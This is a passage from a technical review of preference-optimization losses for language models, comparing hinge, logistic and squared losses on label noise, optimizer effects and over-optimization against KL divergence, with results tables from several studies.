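As training continues, more of a hinge loss's gradient comes from pairs that are hard to separate. In RePO's run, 58% of the pairs were above the threshold by step 400, so the other 42% supplied the whole gradient. Some of these pairs are hard because their responses are so similar that each update widens the margin only slightly. Others contradict the rest of the data or have the wrong label.

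Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the model has learned the true preferences, so that it favours the better response by 12 nats in every pair. Under the recorded labels, the correctly labelled pairs have a margin of 12 nats and the mislabelled pairs have a margin of −12.

| Loss | Weight of a correctly labelled pair | Weight of a mislabelled pair | Share of total weight from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
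| Either loss, at a margin of zero | equal | equal | 10% |
| Logistic, β = 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 27% |
| Hinge, δ = 10 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Once the correctly labelled pairs have passed the threshold, all of the hinge loss's gradient comes from mislabelled pairs. This gradient lowers the margins of similar, correctly labelled pairs until they drop below the threshold and contribute an opposing gradient. If the model can memorize individual pairs, it can also learn the wrong preference for each mislabelled pair with little opposing gradient from the others.

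The 10% in this example may be too low. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, are noisy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on deliberately flipped labels with DPO, IPO and the reference-relative hinge. The data were statements expressing particular behaviours, and they tested whether the model ranked new pairs correctly. How quickly accuracy fell as noise increased depended on how clearly the data separated the two kinds of statement.

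Their theory gives a better result than the example above. If the data are well separated and there are enough samples, the error rate stays near zero until the share of flipped labels approaches one half. However, this guarantee covers only early training, while the loss is within a constant factor of its starting value. Until pairs reach the threshold, the hinge loss is linear and gives every label the same weight, so the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones. The guarantee does not cover long runs in which most of the correctly labeled pairs have passed the threshold and no longer contribute to the gradient.

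Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, identify a property that protects a loss throughout training. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K. If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the average loss on a pair is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

For ε below one half, this has the same minimum as the loss on clean labels. The hinge loss satisfies the condition only for margins between −δ and δ, where the two terms sum to 2δ. Beyond δ, the sum grows with the margin, because the flipped label's loss keeps rising after the correct label's has reached zero.

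Either of two simple changes makes the hinge symmetric. One is to remove the threshold, which leaves a straight line, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. The other is to cap the loss at 2δ, so that a pair with a margin below −δ also gets no gradient. This second version, the ramp loss, ignores the mislabelled pairs in the example, but it also ignores correctly labelled pairs that the model ranks badly wrong.

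Developers who know the flip rate can instead correct the hinge loss for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes replacing the loss with one whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. The only function with this property is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Applying the correction to a hinge removes the stopping point for individual pairs. With ε = 0.1, a pair whose margin is above δ is still pushed towards a wider margin, with a weight of 0.125. Mislabelled copies of the pair would push the margin down with a weight of 1.125, so with one flipped label for every nine correct ones, the pushes above δ cancel on average. A dataset with a single label per pair has no such copies, so the cancellation has to come from other, similar pairs.

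Most methods for noisy labels reduce the weight of suspect pairs rather than pairs the model has already learned. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes several, including its own learned weighting of the pairs and an earlier method that suppresses gradients from uncertain pairs. Flipping a label reverses the direction of a pair's effect but not its size, so the method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang et al., 2026) can find the pairs that would do the most damage if flipped. It removes them without knowing which labels are wrong, so it also removes useful pairs.

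Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a hinge often keeps the wrong pairs. In their experiment, continued training on the least influential third of pairs, many of which they consider noisy or ambiguous, pushed the average held-out margin below zero. Influence also rose with a pair's current margin, with a correlation of 0.67 for the Llama model, so the low-margin pairs that a hinge keeps tended to be the least helpful. Training on the middle third worked best. Their selection method, an approximation to keeping such pairs that takes little compute, used 50% to 64% of the data and raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all of it.

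*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* also does the opposite of a hinge, lowering SimPO's target for pairs with small margins and raising it for pairs with large ones. The paper tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct with flipped labels. Each score below is the mean of three win rates: AlpacaEval 2 with length control, AlpacaEval 2 without it, and Arena-Hard.

| Loss | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
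|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| SimPO with softened labels | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| SimPO with dynamic targets | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 |

Dynamic targets scored highest at every noise level, but their score also fell the most as noise increased, by 4.3 points compared with 3.8 for SimPO. This suggests a better method overall more than greater robustness to wrong labels. None of the three losses has a hard cutoff, so the results don't show whether the score would drop more with a hinge loss.

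### The supervised term

The supervised term in SLiC-HF, −λ log π(y_ref), keeps making the good response y_ref more likely after the hinge loss reaches zero. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues found that the choice of y_ref made little difference. The win rate, as measured by their ranking model, was 86.2% when y_ref was the original fine-tuning target and 85.5% when it was the best of the model's own candidates.

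If y_ref is the chosen response, the supervised term can push a satisfied pair back below the threshold. In the earlier example of displacement, the squared gradient lengths were 1 for the chosen response and 3 for the rejected one, and their dot product was 1.5. With λ = 1 and the hinge switched off, an update raises the chosen response by 1 nat and the rejected one by 1.5, so the margin shrinks by 0.5. If the margin falls below the threshold, the hinge switches on again. With both terms active, the next update raises the chosen response by 0.5 and leaves the rejected one unchanged, which restores the margin. The margin then stays near δ while both responses keep becoming more likely. The supervised term's push fades only as the probabilities of the chosen response's tokens approach one.

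In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated their Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiments with better-labelled pairs and measured the benefits and drawbacks of a supervised term. The table adds RRHF, which uses a hinge with a threshold of zero on the average log-probability, and KTO, which learns from individual responses marked as good or bad.

| Method | Shape of the preference loss | Supervised term | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
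|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 68.69% | 26.0% |
| SLiC-HF | Hinge | Yes | 68.23% | 33.9% |
| RRHF | Hinge | Yes | 58.68% | 37.9% |
| CPO (contrastive) | Logistic | Yes | 67.78% | 34.1% |
| SimPO with a supervised term | Logistic | Yes | 64.06% | 41.4% |
| SimPO | Logistic | No | 55.65% | 53.7% |
| DPO | Logistic | No | 54.51% | 48.2% |
| IPO | Squared | No | 56.33% | 46.8% |
| KTO | Sigmoid, on single responses | No | 66.41% | 34.1% |

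Adding the supervised term to SimPO recovered 8.4 points on GSM8K but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.3 points. Meng and colleagues conclude that the term's usefulness depends on the task and the training set-up.

SLiC-HF kept almost all of the starting model's mathematical ability, but the comparison doesn't show that the hinge was responsible. CPO did nearly as well with a logistic loss and the same kind of supervised term. RRHF lost 10 points despite having both a hinge and a supervised term, while KTO, which has neither, lost only about 2. Meng and colleagues didn't test SLiC-HF without its supervised term, since the smallest λ they tried was 0.1. They also tried thresholds only up to 2 nats. Total log-probabilities can easily differ by more than that, so many pairs had probably passed the threshold before training began, leaving the supervised term as their only source of gradient.

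RePO uses a hinge without a supervised term, but its GSM8K score can't fill this gap because Wu and colleagues' results aren't comparable with Meng and colleagues'. On better-labelled pairs, SimPO scored almost 16 points higher in Wu and colleagues' tests.

The methods in the table that kept the most mathematical ability generally improved least on AlpacaEval 2, so a simpler explanation may be that they changed the model less. Meng and colleagues later varied SimPO's learning rate and tested the models on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt. The starting model scored 78.5% in this format.

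| SimPO learning rate | GSM8K, no examples | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 77.9% | 38.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 77.0% | 44.6% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4% | 53.7% |

Halving the learning rate preserved nearly all of the mathematical ability and gave a higher AlpacaEval 2 score than adding the supervised term. Whether mathematical ability drops also depends on the model. Gemma-2-9B's score on the same mathematics test rose from 87.4% to 88.0% after SimPO, and changing the learning rate made little difference.

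### Fresh pairs from the current model

A hinge loss can reach zero on every pair in a fixed list, but this is much harder if developers keep sampling new pairs from the model as it trains. A judge that must pick the better of two responses will pick one even when the difference is trivial, and it may pick wrongly. If developers also reset the reference model to the current one, every new pair starts with a reference-relative margin of zero, which is below any positive threshold.

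Sampling can keep producing unsatisfied pairs even with a plain margin. Suppose a model gives short answers and has learned to make a good answer 22,000 times as likely as a bad one, a margin of 10 nats. New data will almost never include that pair, because the model will almost never write the bad answer. The new pairs will have answers with similar probabilities, which the hinge loss still pushes apart.

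*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* studies what happens when an objective related to SimPO's meets fresh data. The paper starts from reinforcement learning that maximizes

average reward + α × entropy,

where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over responses. The same steps that lead from RLHF to DPO then give a logistic loss on the plain log-probability margin, with no reference model. SimPO adds length normalization and the target margin γ, which do not follow from the derivation.

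The experiments then optimized the reward directly. Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters wrote summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning updated the Pythia models. The entropy bonus was −(β/|y|) log π(y | x), with six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. Other runs used a KL penalty instead. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against human-written ones.

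| Model size | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | Over-optimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷; better than fine-tuning alone |
| 2.8B | Over-optimized | Over-optimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸; no better than fine-tuning alone |
| 6.9B | Over-optimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

With a KL penalty, all three models trained stably at 10⁻⁶. The entropy bonus doesn't explain the stable 1B runs either, because training worked about as well without it.

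The paper's explanation is that the entropy bonus does not pull the model back towards its reference. A KL penalty does, because it grows as the model moves away. The entropy bonus grows as the model's own responses become less probable. At β = 0.1, a response averaging −1 nat per token gets a bonus of 0.1, and one averaging −2 gets 0.2, so drifting towards unlikely text can increase the reward. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented over-optimization in the 1B model at 10⁻⁶, but no setting made the 2.8B model improve stably, and neither did much tighter limits on the size of each policy update.

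The study covers more than 40 configurations, but all on one task and with only one random seed each. It did not test a hinge loss on resampled pairs. Its explanation still applies to that case, because a zero gradient does not pull the model back towards the reference if new pairs move it away.

The paper suggests that SimPO works better on fixed data because the data limit what it can learn and the target margin replaces part of the reference model's role. Its own SimPO runs fit this only partly, because fixed data did not prevent over-optimization without a low learning rate. On fixed pairs, Pythia-1B over-optimized at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, as mentioned earlier, but trained well at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

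### Momentum and rescaling

Most of these experiments use Adam or its variant AdamW, which do not apply each gradient directly. Leaving out small corrections, each parameter changes by

η · M/√V,

where M is a running average of recent gradients and V is a running average of their squares. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, as in many other projects, M keeps 90% of its previous value at each step and V keeps 99.9%.

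The average M acts as momentum. A gradient enters it with a weight of 0.1, then contributes 0.09 at the next step, 0.081 at the one after, and so on. Only 10% of a pair's total effect comes at the step that uses it, and the rest comes later. A hinge loss gives a pair zero gradient once its margin reaches the threshold, but this doesn't cancel the earlier gradients still in M. Suppose a pair is 0.1 nats short of its threshold and its gradient is worth 1 nat in total. The first step brings the pair to the threshold, and the following ones carry it 0.9 nats past. If many pairs have pushed in the same direction for a long time and their gradients then all become zero, the remaining momentum adds up to about nine more full steps.

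The average V can increase the influence of the pairs that are still active. Suppose the gradient has a constant size for 200 steps, then falls to a tenth of that because most pairs have passed the threshold. Plain gradient descent would then take steps a tenth as large. Adam's steps initially shrink by about the same amount, but they grow again as the larger gradients fade from V. By step 467, when RePO's run ends, they are 1.6 times as large as under plain gradient descent. By step 2,200 they are about five times as large, and they eventually return to their original size even though the gradient is still a tenth of what it was. If the remaining pairs are mostly mislabelled, Adam gives them more influence the longer training continues.

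These figures are calculated from Adam's update rule, not measured in a training run, and they assume a constant learning rate. Meng and colleagues, like many developers, lower the learning rate towards zero over the run, which shrinks the late steps whatever the loss. AdamW can also move a model whose pairs have all passed the threshold, because its optional weight decay setting shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, even when the gradient is zero.

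## Over-optimization measured under hinge, logistic and squared losses

A hinge loss may not prevent over-optimization if other pairs and the optimizer keep moving the model after a pair passes the threshold. Two 2024 studies tested this on Reddit summaries by training models with several losses and tracking quality as KL divergence from the reference model grew.

### Three losses at three model sizes

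Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and SLiC. They use "SLiC" to mean the reference-relative hinge loss without a supervised term. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, then trained each model with each loss at seven values of β. As the paper writes the losses, IPO's target and SLiC's threshold are both 1/β nats, so the two losses set the same margin at a given β.

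Training made one pass over 92,000 human comparisons in batches of 128, or about 720 steps. At several points in each run, the model summarized 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared these summaries with the ones in the dataset.

All three losses led to over-optimization. The win rate rose with KL divergence at first and then fell. When β was small, which loosens the constraint, the win rate in most runs peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, while KL divergence kept rising. That quarter is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. No pair had appeared twice by then, so repetition can't explain the decline.

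DPO and SLiC performed similarly. One likely reason is that a small β gives SLiC a high threshold. At β = 0.01, the threshold would be 100 nats, which few pairs are likely to reach in 180 steps. Quality can therefore start to fall before most pairs reach the threshold, too early for the cutoff to prevent it.

IPO was less prone to over-optimization and ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, IPO showed little or no decline. The smallest model did badly under all three losses, moving much further from its reference and starting to get worse almost immediately. The researchers also trained Gemma-2-2B on dialogue data with DPO and SLiC, and saw the same rise and fall.

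The gain in quality fits the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues defined d the same way in earlier work on separate reward models, while Wu and colleagues fitted the curve for RePO with the average margin as d. The gain is largest at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality more than they support this particular formula.

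Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly predicted the win rate well. There was almost no relationship for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO only because larger models did better on both measures. A hinge loss close to zero therefore shows that most training pairs have passed the threshold, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the model's own summaries.

Length is one feature that models can exploit. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. Length was a better predictor for smaller models and for those kept closer to the reference. Adding a length penalty to models with 2.8 billion parameters changed the curve of win rate against KL divergence, but did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it steeper.

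They also suggest why over-optimization occurs without a separate reward model. On their account, the trained model's next-token scores act as estimates of how good the finished response will be. The value of a partial response then depends on the estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never follow it in the data. If v is a token's estimate and π_ref its reference probability, that value is

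β log Σ π_ref · e^(v/β).

Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two tokens whose estimates are 0 and 1. The value is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. A small β gives nearly all the weight to the higher estimate, and if that estimate is too high, the error carries over to earlier tokens. The argument applies to the hinge and squared losses as well as the logistic loss, but the paper does not test it.

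### Six losses and a known judge

Tang and colleagues replaced human raters with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. They used it to relabel a summarization dataset and later to judge the trained models, so the labels and the measure of quality came from the same source. They compared the trained models with one trained directly against the preference model.

They trained much smaller models, whose size the paper gives as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. Each run lasted 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate, and they tested the model every 2,000 steps. The six losses were the logistic, exponential, Savage, hinge, squared and truncated squared losses, all applied to the reference-relative margin.

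For every loss, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, with peaks of similar height at similar KL divergences. With the logistic loss, runs at different values of β fell on different parts of what looked like a single curve. Models trained at β = 0.01 quickly moved far past the peak, while those trained at β = 100 stayed so close to the reference model that they had difficulty reaching the peak.

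The best β was about 1 for the two squared losses and mostly about 10 for the others. In another of the paper's analyses, the best β for the logistic loss was about 1, so the optimum may be broad. The losses also differed in how close they kept the model to its reference at large β. The last column below gives each loss's resting point, as a scaled margin βm, for a pair that splits raters 90 to 10, calculated as in the earlier table.

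| Loss | Gradient on a pair past its target | KL divergence at large β | Resting point, 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Pulls the margin back | Lowest | 0.80 |
| Truncated squared | None | Lowest | 0.80 |
| Hinge | None | Middle | 1 |
| Exponential | Widens the margin | Highest | 1.10 |
| Logistic | Widens the margin | Highest | 2.20 |
| Savage | Widens the margin | Highest | 2.20 |

The gradient past the target can't fully explain this order. The hinge and truncated squared losses have the same target and zero gradient past it, yet the truncated squared loss kept KL divergence lower. The squared loss pulls margins back toward the target and the truncated version doesn't, yet both were among the losses with the lowest KL divergence.

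The resting points match the order better, though not for every pair. When raters split 70 to 30, the hinge loss rests at a wider margin than the logistic loss. Overshooting may also matter, because at β = 10 the target is only 0.1 nats, which one update could easily exceed. The gradient of the squared losses shrinks as a pair approaches its target, while the hinge gradient stays at full size until the pair reaches it.

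In a separate test, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had PaLM-2, a Google model, compare 2,000 summaries with the fine-tuned model's. Almost all the losses did best at β between 0.1 and 1, and their peaks were again similar. The best β was lower than in the other test, so it depends on the labels or the judge as well as the loss.

### Does a threshold change the curve or only the stopping point?

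| | Rafailov and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters | One size, below 1 billion |
| Source of labels | Human raters | Preference model |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | The same preference model |
| Length of training | About 720 steps | 20,000 steps |
| Prompts per test | 256 | 256 |
| Hinge compared with logistic | Similar | Similar curve; lower KL divergence at large β |
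| Squared compared with logistic | Lower KL divergence, less over-optimization | Similar curve; lower KL divergence at large β |

Most of these results can be explained if quality depends on how far the model has moved from its reference, and the loss, β and training time affect quality only by changing that distance. A threshold would then change where training ends on the curve of quality against distance, but not the curve itself. Any loss could reach the peak with the right β and number of steps, and could also go past it.

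Tang and colleagues' overlapping curves are the best evidence for this reading. One model supplied both the labels and the judgments, so a mismatch between raters and judge can't have caused the decline. The other study, done at larger scale and with human labels, also fits, since DPO and SLiC behaved similarly in it.

IPO's result with the 6.9-billion-parameter model is the main evidence against the idea that all losses share a curve. If they do, IPO should also decline once its KL divergence is high enough. It may not have reached that point, since it kept KL divergence lower than DPO did at the same β. In that case the result supports a shared curve. But if IPO reached the KL divergence at which DPO declines and kept its quality, the squared loss produced a better curve. Running IPO at a smaller β, or for longer, until its KL divergence passes the value at which DPO peaks would distinguish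 these explanations.

The evidence that the curves are the same is also imprecise. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so two losses could differ by several points at the same KL divergence without a visible gap. Pooling many checkpoints helps, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

Other changes to training do seem to move the curve, as the length penalty did in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) found another case with Gemma-2-2B on dialogue data in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, ε-DPO, keeps the logistic loss but adjusts β for each pair. It estimates how well the model would separate the two responses at a slightly higher and a slightly lower β, then moves β in the direction that separates them better. They compared it with two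 versions of TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. TR-DPO moved further from the original model and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL divergence.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* trained a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on Reddit summaries for four epochs. By the second epoch, DPO's win rate against the starting model had fallen well below 50%. A variant called SquaredPO, which changes the measure of distance from the reference model and is unrelated to IPO's squared loss, avoided this drop. Because the comparison is by epoch, it does not show whether SquaredPO followed a better over-optimization curve than DPO or moved along the same curve more slowly.

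To isolate the hinge's effect, an experiment would have to change only how sharply the loss bends at the threshold. SimPO's loss divided by β allows this, because raising β while the target per token stays fixed turns it into RePO's hinge. Kruzhilov likewise describes β in DPO as the sharpness of a soft hinge. Neither of the 2024 comparisons varied sharpness with the threshold fixed, because β set the sharpness of the logistic loss but the threshold of the hinge.

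A controlled comparison of the three losses would have to use the same starting model, pairs, pair order, score, threshold, optimizer and learning rate, with no supervised term. Every run would need to continue past its peak so that quality could be compared at equal KL divergence, measured on the model's own responses. About 2,200 prompts would reduce the standard error of the difference between two win rates to 1.5 percentage points, and repeating the runs with several random seeds would show how much they vary.

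Wu and colleagues came close to this design when they tested SimPO at increasing values of β while holding the target per token fixed. But the win rates alone don't show whether the sharper loss produced a better curve or a better stopping point on the same curve.

### SLiC-HF and SimPO on chat benchmarks

The most visible comparison between a hinge and a logistic loss comes from the SimPO paper, where SLiC-HF did far worse than SimPO. Meng and colleagues report these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

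| Method | Score | Preference loss | Supervised term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Total | Hinge | Yes | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| CPO (contrastive) | Total | Logistic | Yes | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| RRHF | Per token | Hinge | Yes | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| SimPO without length normalization | Total | Logistic | No | 11.9% | 19.1% | – | – |
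| SimPO | Per token | Logistic | No | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO leads SLiC-HF by 8.0 to 17.8 points, but the two methods also differ in their score, supervised term and threshold. SLiC-HF's threshold was at most 2 nats for a whole response, while SimPO's target for Mistral-Base corresponds to 160 nats when both responses are 200 tokens long.

SimPO's length-normalized score accounts for much of its lead over SLiC-HF. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalization, the lead shrank from 10.6 points to 1.0 on Mistral-Base, and on Mistral-Instruct SimPO fell 5 points behind. That version still used the logistic loss, so the loss alone can't explain SimPO's advantage.

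CPO is SLiC-HF's closest logistic counterpart, with the same score and the same kind of supervised term. The two were within 2 points of each other in all four set-ups. This is only weak evidence that the shape of the loss mattered little, because both methods may have behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Meng and colleagues gave CPO's supervised term a weight of 1 and tried β only up to 0.1, so the preference loss could give each response a weight of at most 0.1. SLiC-HF's low threshold probably left its supervised term dominant too.

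RRHF uses the same score as SimPO and has a hinge, but it trails SimPO by 6.8 to 13.4 points. Its supervised term may be the reason. Adding a supervised term to SimPO also lowered the win rate, and RePO, which applies a hinge to the same score without a supervised term, slightly outscored SimPO.

The ranking also varies by benchmark. On Arena-Hard with Mistral-Instruct, SimPO scored 21.0%, SLiC-HF 18.9% and DPO 16.3%. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, SLiC-HF scored 7.8 and SimPO 7.6, though Meng and colleagues warn that MT-Bench separates methods poorly.

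These benchmarks compare finished models, so they can't show whether SLiC-HF followed a worse curve of score against KL divergence or stopped too early on the same one. On Mistral-Base, lowering β improved SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score even though KL divergence rose, so those models had probably not reached their peak score. If so, a method that moved the model less would score lower for that reason alone.

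Later tables can make the SLiC-HF result look better confirmed than it is. Lee and colleagues list the same 24.1% and 26.9%, but they took these figures from the SimPO paper. RePO's comparison also contains both figures, so it probably isn't a separate replication either.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* compares other losses more carefully, though it does not include a hinge loss. Each method was tested with at least six values of β and four learning rates, mainly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but also on Mistral 7B and on Qwen models of up to 14 billion. After this tuning, methods including IPO and SimPO did no better than DPO. That conflicts with the SimPO paper and with the replication by Jang and colleagues, who used the original set-ups. Whether SimPO has an advantage may therefore depend on the training recipe. The methods differed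 mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, so a comparison on very easy or very hard tasks could miss a real difference.

### How much optimization the data can support

The theory that Aouad and colleagues published in September 2026 sets a ceiling on improvement that applies to every loss. They model each possible response as having a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

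σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit that K places on the gain follows from a general inequality relating KL divergence to averages. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can at best choose the highest-reward response among those 2pM. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and setting n = 2pM gives nearly the same expression.

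With 92,000 comparisons, as in Rafailov and colleagues' dataset, the data limit is 12.1 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt. The maximum gain is then 4.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by 9%, to 5.4σ.

The ceiling holds however developers use the comparisons, so the hinge, logistic and squared losses can't exceed it. This agrees with the idea that the loss mainly determines how far the model moves. But two losses could still produce different gains below the ceiling, so their curves need not match.

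To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, used those models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward reached. This reward grew roughly with the square root of log M. That formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation, even when noise changed a third of the labels. With the smallest reward models, log M without the square root fitted about equally well.

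The theory is more useful for adjusting a KL budget than for choosing one, because p is unknown. Picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. If p were 1, the limit would be 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons and would already exceed 8.0 nats at a few thousand, so more data beyond that point should have made no difference. More data still helped, so either p was far below 1 or the reward models learned inefficiently from the comparisons. The experiment also didn't train a language model on the preferences, and it used only the logistic loss for its reward models.

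The hinge threshold δ does not adjust to this limit on KL divergence. For a dataset ten times as large, the theory allows only slightly more KL divergence, but one pass at the same batch size would involve ten times as many updates, and δ would still limit only the margin of each pair.
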